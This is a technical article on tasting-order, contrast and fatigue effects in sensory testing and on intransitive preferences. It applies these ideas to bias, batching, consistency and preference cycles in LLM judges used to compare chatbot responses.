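Adaptation and fatigue mainly reduce sensitivity. If adaptation halves the impressions two products make while the noise stays the same, δ falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the better product's win rate falls from 76% to 64%. Carryover and contrast can do more damage because they raise or lower the impression of one product, which can change the winner.

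### Three cups of apple juice

*Effects of order of tasting in sensory difference tests* (2009) examined adaptation and contrast with two easily confused versions of apple juice. Assessors tasted three samples, two of one version and one of the other, and picked the one that differed in a named way. The researchers varied how assessors rinsed between samples and compared the results with two existing models of tasting order. Both models came from work with simpler test liquids, and neither could explain the results for juice.

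The researchers therefore built a new model on Thurstone's approach. It includes adaptation that builds up as the assessor moves through the three cups, and a mental contrast between them. It explained differences between individual trios of samples, which the older models could not. However, the researchers developed it to explain these same apple juice results, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for another drink would be.

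A simplified calculation shows how much adaptation alone can affect accuracy. Suppose the stronger juice is one noise unit stronger than the other, and each successive cup tastes 0.3 units weaker than it would have in the previous position. Assessors would identify the stronger juice 63% of the time without adaptation, but with adaptation they would identify it 75% of the time when it comes first and only 49% when it comes last.

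### Rinsing, resting and balancing

Rinsing removes traces of the last sample, and a rest gives the senses time to recover. Short sessions limit adaptation and boredom. A warm-up sample, which the assessor tastes but doesn't judge, makes the first test sample follow another sample too, as Mitchell's extra whiskey did. None of these removes contrast, because an assessor with a clean mouth still remembers how good the last sample was.

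Testers can distribute the remaining influence evenly. In a Williams design, every sample appears equally often in each position and follows every other sample equally often. For four samples, a quarter of the assessors follow each row:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In the four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each sample appears once in every position, which balances position effects. Each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours also appears once, which balances carryover from the preceding sample.

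Balancing position alone does not prevent uneven carryover. If the rows were ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each sample would still appear once in every position, but B would follow A in three of the four rows. A bitter aftertaste from A would then mostly affect how B tastes.

Even a Williams design leaves some carryover in the raw averages, because no sample follows itself. Let c_A be the amount that sample A adds to the score of the next sample, and likewise for B, C and D. A's average includes a quarter of c_B, c_C and c_D, while B's includes a quarter of c_A, c_C and c_D, so the difference between their averages is off by (c_B − c_A)/4. Williams (1949) developed the design in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* so that analysts could estimate this error and subtract it. Williams showed that n samples need n different orders if n is even and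 2n if n is odd. MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989) applied these designs to consumer tests in *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* and published serving orders for 4 to 16 samples, with about 50 consumers for each.

Randomising the order is easier, but it balances carryover only on average across participants, not within each person's sequence (Brooks, *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*). One alternative is a single long sequence in which every sample follows every sample, including itself, once. Nonyane and Theobald, in *DesignSequence Page for Sensory Studies*, list such sequences for 6 to 34 samples, arranged so that samples also recur at regular intervals. These sequences remove the error of (c_B − c_A)/4, but with six samples the assessor has to taste 37 times, which would cause the fatigue the tester wants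 to avoid.

### First and last in a long sequence

Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, gave 142 people two, three, four or five glasses of wine and asked for their favourite at the end. The participants expected different wines of one grape variety, but every glass contained the same wine, as in a placebo pair. Of the 32 people who had two glasses, 22 chose the first. In the longer series, the first glass was also chosen more often than the second and third. In series of four and five, the last glass also had an advantage, but only among people who knew a lot about wine.

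Mantonakis and colleagues explain both advantages with a series of paired comparisons. The taster compares each new wine with the current favourite, which wins 70% of the time. The first of five glasses then has to survive four challenges and the last has to win only once:

| Glasses | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | – | – | – |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | – | – |
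| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The model fits the observed choices better if later favourites are harder to beat. It also wrongly predicts a small advantage for the last of three glasses among knowledgeable tasters. Most of the groups had only about 33 people, so the study can't test these refinements very precisely.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer looks for the best of five responses by comparing the current winner with one new response at a time. If the judge has no position bias and the five are equally good, the last response wins 50% of the time and the first wins 6%. Swapping the two responses in each comparison does not fix this. The developer has to randomise the order in which responses enter, or compare every pair.

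Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, in *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory, using records of 136 tastings at a shop in New Zealand. Each tasting had seven whiskies, with beer and water between them and five or six minutes for each. The last whisky was rated 8.59 out of 10 on average and the middle one 8.16. The first had no clear advantage. Position alone explained about 4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 18% for alcohol content.

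The whiskies were not served in random order, because the shop's manager tended to put stronger ones later. Quigley-McBride and colleagues adjusted for alcohol content, age and the particular whisky, and later whiskies still had an advantage. Drunkenness is an unlikely explanation, since people also tended to name the last whisky as their favourite after the first round of small sips. But the manager may have saved good bottles for the end in ways the adjustments missed, so the wine study is stronger evidence that position itself matters.

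### Better beside a worse one

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a rule for contrast in 1965, known as range-frequency theory. He suggested that a rating combines an item's place between the lowest and highest items in the set with its rank among them:

rating = w × (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

S is the strength or quality of the item, N is the number of items, and rank 1 is the lowest. The weight w is often close to one half. Here is how the rule rates an item with a quality of 50 in different company, with w = 0.5:

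| Other items in the set | Range part | Rank part | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 10, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule never reverses the order of two items in the same set, because the better item has both the higher range part and the higher rank. It can reverse the order of items from different sets. If an item of quality 60 replaced the 50 in the second set, it would get 0.44, which is lower than the rating of the item of quality 50 in the first set. A tester who rates products in separate sessions and then compares the ratings could therefore pick the wrong winner.

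Contrast in liking is called hedonic contrast. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an example in which people rated a song higher when it was on a playlist of bad songs than when it was on a playlist of great ones.

People can also choose against an item just because it differs from the others. In a three-sample preference test, the tester serves two identical samples and a different one, called the odd sample. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) used pairs of orange juices that people could hardly tell apart and were not expected to have a preference between. The 256 consumers tended to choose against the odd sample in every version of the test. This bias undermines the practice of dropping people who state a preference between the identical samples and trusting the remaining answers. Serving each juice as the odd sample equally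 often gives both the same disadvantage.

An LLM judge could have the same bias when it ranks several responses and two of them are nearly identical. To check, a developer can take two responses, A and B, and have the judge rank A against two slightly reworded copies of B, then B against two slightly reworded copies of A. If the single response does worse both times, the judge has penalized it for being different.

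### Several items in one prompt

A developer who sends each pair in a separate call does not need rests or Williams designs, unless the developer's software copies earlier results into the prompt.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes the score a judge gives. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4. This lowered the new scores of seven judges, by 0.71 points on average for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. These prompts also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the added information reduced the effect on scores.

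When a judge evaluates many items in one conversation, earlier answers can also affect later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average, and by more for items that the model had answered inconsistently in fresh conversations.

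Temkit describes the shift as being toward the earlier verdicts. But the average bias score is negative, which by the paper's definition means a shift away from them, so the direction is unclear. The shift was the same size after five questions as after fifty, which doesn't fit fatigue. The position of the one-sided answers in the conversation also made no difference. A Williams design would therefore help little here, because it balances only the immediately preceding item.

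LLM judges can also show contrast of the kind Parducci described. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), models graded the relevance of a series of documents to a search topic. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B generally gave later documents lower scores when the earlier ones were more relevant, although the effect was missing or reversed for some topics. These models are old, but the result suggests that a judge's scores don't always shift toward those of earlier items.

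The most detailed experiment tests batching, where a developer lists many items in one prompt and asks for a verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models judge 2,000 online comments for harm and 2,000 students' answers for correctness, in random batches of 25. Regrouping the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instructions, changed only 4% to 8%. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions after regrouping. Regrouping changed only 3% to 4% of the small models' star ratings of reviews, a much easier task.

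Average accuracy hardly showed the problem, because some items gained from their new neighbours while others lost. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that score search results. Two training methods produced rankings of nearly equal quality, but when the researchers shuffled the input, the sets of results above a threshold overlapped by 66% with one method and 84% with the other.

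Xie and Alanwar explain with a threshold model, much like Thurstone's, why small influences can change so many decisions. Suppose a share D of the variance in a judge's scores comes from the surrounding items, and half of all scores lie above the threshold. Two random batches then disagree on a share of items equal to

arccos(1 − D)/π

where the arccosine is in radians. If the surroundings contribute just 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions change. If they contribute 10%, 14.4% change. A preference label is also a threshold decision, since A wins whenever the felt difference is above zero, so batches of pairs should be vulnerable in the same way. There seems to be no published experiment on this with several pairs in one prompt.

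Rearranging each batch and taking a majority vote is the closest equivalent to a balanced serving order, but it only partly solves the problem. After a vote across nine orders, 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches remained, partly because the same neighbours were still present. Smaller batches helped only a little. Even with five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those the model made when it saw each item alone.

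Judging each item separately makes the verdicts independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Xie and Alanwar compared single-item verdicts with the majority verdict from 15 random batches. When the two differed, the batched verdict matched the human label more often in four of ten combinations of model and task. Batching also improved the larger models' accuracy on the harm task. Still, a developer who wants each label to depend only on its own pair should use separate calls.

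Separate calls cost only modestly more than batches when the provider offers a discount for text repeated across calls. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price. The instructions then cost the equivalent of 100 tokens per item in separate calls, compared with 40 per item in a batch of 25 at full price. If each response pair is 1,000 tokens long, using separate calls raises input costs by about 6%.

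Batching the criteria for a single response can also make a judge less reliable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole list. The combined call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. The effect on training was weaker, since models trained with the combined calls still scored higher in six of 16 comparisons.

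Some developers deliberately add another item as a reference, much like a warm-up sample. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing the judge a scored example from the same category before each response. All four responses to a question get the same example. This is sensible because a shift that affects all four equally can't change their order, whereas using a different example for each response could create false differences between them.

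Length can also be a problem within a single call. Temkit cites research showing that models use information in the middle of a long input less than information at its beginning or end. This resembles inattention, but a rest would not fix it. Two very long responses may need a different remedy, such as extracting the relevant points from each before comparing them.

### Tired annotators and changing models

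Human annotators get tired. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. This looks like people repeating a label without much thought, although runs also lengthen when one kind of text becomes more frequent.

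Sentiment labels are not preference labels, and three people are a very small sample. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in an annotator's condition could distort preference labels and persist through training. A developer can test for this by putting the same pairs early in some annotators' sessions and late in others'. Lower agreement with a trusted answer late in the session would indicate lower sensitivity, and a larger share of ties would suggest a higher criterion for declaring a preference.

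A model doesn't tire between calls, but the provider can replace it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may update a model without notice and recommends repeating validation tests regularly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the proposals and scoring procedure fixed. The new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. Two random selections of 30% would differ by 70% on average, so the two versions' selections had little in common.

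Direct comparisons protect against uniform changes in severity, because a judge that becomes harsher by the same amount on every response still picks the same winner in each pair. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the average severity of 12 judges differed by up to 219 points on an essay scale of 0 to 1,000. But comparisons don't protect against a new version of a judge having a different position bias or favoring different qualities.

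To detect such changes, a developer can have the judge compare a fixed set of pairs at regular intervals and check which verdicts change. The set should include swapped pairs, placebo pairs and pairs with small known differences, so that a change in b, τ or δ shows up separately. Without a fixed set, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot or its judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to distinguish the two by replacing a judge with a smaller model or giving it a stricter prompt.

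### Scoring responses separately or together

Even in a separate call, the judge sees the two responses side by side, which can help it notice small differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* showed that when GPT-5 had scored two responses equally, it could usually pick the better one by comparing them directly, and it named a winner for 97.9% of such pairs. Across all 7,000 pairs in the test, direct comparison raised accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting each tie as half right. About 500 of those pairs were easy, so both figures are higher than they would be on close pairs alone.

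Comparison also has a drawback, since it can draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, used 319 adversarial pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other only looks good. They also used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

| Judge | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared |
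|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

GPT-3.5's result of 36% is below the 50% expected from random choices, so the direct comparison must have led it to prefer the attractive but wrong response. For GPT-4o, the difference between the methods on adversarial pairs is small enough to be due to chance. The newest of these judges dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show whether the best judges of 2026 still have this weakness.

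Part of the difference on MT-Bench may instead come from the scoring scale. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores on MT-Bench, which often tie. On the adversarial pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which rarely produces a tie. A finer scale might therefore reduce some of direct comparison's advantage on ordinary pairs.

Jeong and colleagues examined 100 incorrect verdicts that came with explanations, and 64 of the explanations correctly described weaknesses in the responses. They therefore had judges analyse each response in a separate call, then compare the two using both analyses. On adversarial pairs, this raised accuracy from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by three points and left GPT-4o's unchanged.

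Separate scoring can also be cheaper, since scoring four responses takes four calls, while comparing every pair takes six, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring at choosing the best of four responses on a limited budget, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Jeong and colleagues' method needs an extra call for each response, but the developer can reuse the analysis whenever the response appears in another pair.

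## Intransitive preferences

A judge that compares responses in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case the three responses form a circular triad. No set of Thurstone or Bradley-Terry scores agrees with all three verdicts, so a reward model trained on them will mispredict at least one. A judge that scores responses one at a time avoids this problem because numbers have an order, so its scores always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties.

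### Counting circular triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a consistency test based on circular triads in 1940. *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* traces the test to sensory work. Suppose a judge compares every pair of n items once, without ties, and item i wins s_i times. The number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

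The first term counts all possible triples. Every triple that isn't circular has exactly one item that beats the other two, and the second term counts those triples. The largest possible value of T is

T_max = n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd, or n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even

and the coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/T_max. It is 1 for a judge with no circular triads and 0 for a judge with as many as possible.

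Five items with 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins form ten triples. The second term is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, so T = 10 − 7 = 3. The maximum T is 5 × 24/24 = 5, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A random judge would do slightly better than that on average. Three items have eight possible sets of verdicts, two of which are circular, so on average a quarter of a random judge's triads are circular. With five items, that is an average of 2.5 circular triads and a ζ of 0.5. The table shows how much the random judge's result depends on the number of items.

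| Items | Average ζ of a random judge | Chance of no circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.25 | under 0.001% |

A developer with four responses per prompt therefore learns little from one prompt and has to pool results from many. Values of ζ aren't comparable between sets with different numbers of items.

One verdict can have a large effect on ζ. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces Kendall and Babington Smith's example of a dog choosing among six foods. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. That gives five circular triads out of a possible eight and a ζ of 0.375, the average for random choice. Meat's only loss was to apple, which won no other comparison. That one choice accounts for four of the five triads, and reversing it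 would raise ζ to 0.875.

If a judge follows a perfect ranking except for one reversed pair, the number of circular triads equals the number of items ranked between the two, so reversing two neighbours creates none.

### Degrees of transitivity

Counting triads treats every verdict as final, although a judge may answer differently next time. Psychologists therefore define transitivity in terms of win rates. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The three usual definitions, which *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies to a roundworm's choices between odours, set different minimums for A against C:

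| Condition | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60%, the lower of the two rates |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70%, the higher of the two rates |
| Bradley-Terry model | 78% |

A judge's preferences form a cycle only if they violate weak stochastic transitivity, but strong stochastic transitivity also matters when ranking chatbots by their win rates against a fixed baseline. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* explains that the strong condition holds exactly when changing the common opponent never changes which of two items does better against it. If a judge violates this condition, the ranking can depend on the baseline. The same paper cites a review that found little evidence that people violate the weak condition but plenty that they violate the strong one.

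### Cycles from noise alone

A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly has no cyclic preferences, but its individual verdicts can still form cycles. The chance of one is

P(cycle) = P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) + P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

The table gives the result for three items at equal distances on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| Gap between neighbours | Better neighbour wins | Best item beats worst | Chance of a cycle |
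|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

An observed cycle among close items is therefore poor evidence of a cyclic preference. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a long row of equally spaced items. Nearly all the circular triads come from close neighbours, so their number grows in proportion to the number of items, while the number of triples grows with the cube of that number. As the row gets longer, ζ approaches 1 even though the judge is no better at telling neighbours apart.

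Replicates help to separate noise from a real cycle. If the gap between neighbours is 0.4, single verdicts form a cycle 22% of the time, but the majority verdicts from 21 replicates of each pair do so only about 5% of the time. The direction is also informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A > B > C > A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, because the score differences around the loop add up to zero. A judge that keeps going round in the same direction probably has a real cycle. (For a model with its randomness turned off, the replicates need varied order and wording.)

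The analyst can also compare the judge's number of cycles with that of simulated judges. The analyst first fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the replicates, then uses those scores many times over to simulate as many verdicts for each pair as the real judge gave, counting the cycles in the majority verdicts each time. If the real judge has more cycles than 95% of the simulated ones, noise around a single ranking is an unlikely explanation.

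This comparison doesn't work with only one verdict per pair. T then depends only on how many times each item won, and the fitted model reproduces those totals on average, whatever they are. The simulated totals vary around the real ones, which tends to raise the sum of their squares and so lower the simulated T. Even a judge that follows the model perfectly would then seem to have too many circular triads.

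Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a more general version of this test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, with four prompt wordings and in both orders. The tasks were to choose the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, and the person a runaway car should hit. The researchers measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the shortfall with simulations of a judge that has one score per item plus noise. For almost every model, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain. This remained true with the wording and order fixed, so order effects can't be the only cause.

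GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

That example is a cycle, but the test can also reject a judge with no cycle in its preferences, because it assumes equal noise for every item. Suppose A, B and C have average impressions of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 2. C might be a response whose quality is hard to assess. A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 69% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the average impressions give a single ranking.

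### Attributes weighed differently from pair to pair

Real cycles can come from a sensible way of choosing. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. The employer ignores small differences in intelligence and then picks the more experienced applicant. Here is the same pattern for three responses:

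| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a judge picks the more accurate response unless the accuracy scores differ by one point or less, in which case it picks the clearer one. It could then prefer X to Y and Y to Z on clarity, but Z to X on accuracy. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A judge prompt that puts correctness first and uses clarity to break near-ties could produce the same cycle.

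Tversky looked for such cycles in choices between five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in small steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to ignore. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed likely to be intransitive, and had each compare every pair 20 times over five weeks.

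Six of the eight participants made choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity. One participant chose the gamble with the higher prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the best chance of winning over the one with the largest prize 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences had been transitive.

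Among another 36 students, 13 gave the intransitive pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability between gambles. How often a judge's preferences form cycles likewise depends on which responses it compares.

Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of the eight participants, and psychologists have argued about the result ever since. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) recount the dispute in *Violations of transitive preference*. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test, and their corrected version rejected transitivity for only one participant. Later, more accurate methods put the number at three. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used a Bayesian method and found strong evidence of violations for six.

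Ranyard and colleagues then analysed Tversky's data together with four replications. A model with intransitive preferences fitted best for two-thirds of the participants whose choices the researchers' models could predict. So some people seem to have cyclic preferences, at least between gambles chosen to produce them. However, 20 replicates per pair are barely enough to show this for one person.

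The dispute is also a reason to be cautious about summary numbers such as ζ. In *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise the original brain study by Kalenscher and colleagues for sorting participants by its own index of intransitivity, which no model of choice supported. They reclassified the same participants using formal tests.

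### Judges who disagree with each other

Pooling assessors' choices can create a cycle even if no individual assessor's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of assessors rank three products A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century.

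One person can produce the same pattern by using different rankings on different occasions. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* likewise names mixed motivations within a test as a source of intransitive triples. Regenwetter and colleagues found that changing rankings could account for the choices of at least six of Tversky's eight participants.

Pooling transitive rankings can explain a cycle only if its three win rates add up to no more than 200%, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. One of Tversky's participants had win rates of 70%, 60% and 85% around a cycle, which add up to 215%. With 20 replicates per pair, however, the standard error of that total is about 17 points.

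Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model behaves like such a group because it learned from millions of authors and many annotators with different values. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings to each model's choices, and the mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. For choices about whom to sacrifice, the mixture contained the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture was effectively a single ranking, so disagreement between rankings can't explain the intransitivity in those cases.

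How a developer should handle a cycle depends on its source. More replicates reduce cycles caused by noise but make real cycles easier to see. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a training method that treats cycles in AI feedback as random errors and removes them. According to the paper, this can discard valid preferences when responses excel in different ways.

### Cycles and near-ties in LLM judges

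*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) studied preference cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which chatbots are usually compared with one fixed baseline. The researchers gave each pair of responses to two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in both orders and averaged the resulting probabilities.

Xu and colleagues distinguish hard and soft non-transitivity. Non-transitivity is hard when no ranking can satisfy all three verdicts in a triple. Average win rates between 47.5% and 52.5% count as ties, so a triple is also hard if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Soft non-transitivity is the difference between each pair's actual win rate and the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two pairs. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, a rate of 55% for A against C is a soft violation but not a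 hard one.

The table shows the percentage of instructions that produced a hard case, with and without the band for near-ties. Each row is one set of three chatbots.

| Quality gaps, A–B and B–C | GPT-4 Turbo, with band | GPT-4 Turbo, without | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
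| Small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most hard cases disappear when the band is removed, so they involved a near-tie rather than a full cycle. A judge with a criterion τ should produce many such cases. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, both differences can be below τ while their sum is above it.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports higher rates of full cycles, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A judge that answered at random would have a rate of at least 25%.

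Order effects are one source of intransitivity. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the three closely matched chatbots in the last row, its verdicts were intransitive on 68 instructions. On 67 of these, at least one of the three preferences changed with the order of the responses. Verdicts were intransitive on 11% of the 588 instructions with an order-dependent preference, but on only one of the other 217.

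Position bias may not have caused all 67. Preferences change with order mainly when responses are close in quality, and close responses produce more cycles anyway. A reversal also tends to bring the average near 50%, which the researchers count as a tie. Still, using both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's hard cases by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order.

Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions with no order-dependent preference from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of hard cases from 68 to 153. A judge can therefore become less sensitive to order and less transitive at the same time.

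### One baseline or every pair

Cycles on single instructions mostly cancel out when a developer compares chatbots by their overall win rates. Xu and colleagues found no hard cycles among the overall win rates of 20 chatbots with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. But small soft violations still changed the ranking, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank when each of the 20 served as the baseline in turn.

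The alternative is a round robin, in which every chatbot is compared with every other and the analyst fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the results. The table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients both measure this agreement, and 100% means the rankings are identical.

| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
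| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Twenty chatbots form 190 pairs, and the last improvement in Kendall's coefficient means that 13 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 17. Adjusting for response length helped much more. It raised the Spearman correlation of the fixed-baseline ranking by 13.6 points, and then adding the round robin raised it by another 1.4.

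A round robin of 20 chatbots also requires 190 matches instead of 19. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a tournament that ranks each new chatbot by matching it with a few opponents of similar strength. The number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the number of chatbots, and the resulting rankings were almost as good as the round robin's.

### Consistent within a run, stable between runs

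ζ measures whether one set of verdicts fits a ranking, but another set from the same judge may give a different ranking. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could invent a random ranking for each run and follow it perfectly. Its ζ would be 1 every time, and its rankings would have nothing in common. Another judge could repeat the same cycles in every run and always produce the same ranking.

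In one experiment, three small models decided who should get help first, both among households seeking homeless services and among patients arriving at an emergency department. Each model ran twice, judging a random 40% of all pairs each time. The table gives ζ and the Kendall correlation between the two rankings.

| People compared | Llama 3 8B: ζ | Llama: correlation | DeepSeek-R1 8B: ζ | DeepSeek: correlation | Qwen 2.5 7B: ζ | Qwen: correlation |
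|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Families | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Llama had the highest ζ on all three datasets and on a fourth, of single adults, but Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four. Qwen's lead in stability was clear for families but less than 0.003 for young people and emergency patients, which is too small to establish with two runs. Even so, a lower ζ need not mean a less stable ranking.

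Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a developer first have the judge compare every pair in a sample of 30 items, which takes 435 calls, and calculate ζ. If ζ is high but rankings vary between runs, the developer needs more comparisons. They say more data won't help if ζ is low, but their own simulation suggests it does when the cause is noise. At a ζ of 0.5, the correlation between runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons.

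They also report that the share of circular triples barely changed as they included more people, and conclude that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the full set. For any judge, a random sample has the same expected share of circular triples as the full set, so this result can't distinguish between the explanations.

### Does consistency show quality?

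Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that developers overvalue consistency. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two possible verdicts on a pair differ in log-probability by the gap between the items' scores. A judge is almost as likely as not to reverse a verdict on two nearly equal texts, and the reversal hardly affects the ranking, while a reversal on two very different texts is strong evidence of a mistake. An overall reversal rate counts both equally, and most reversals involve close pairs.

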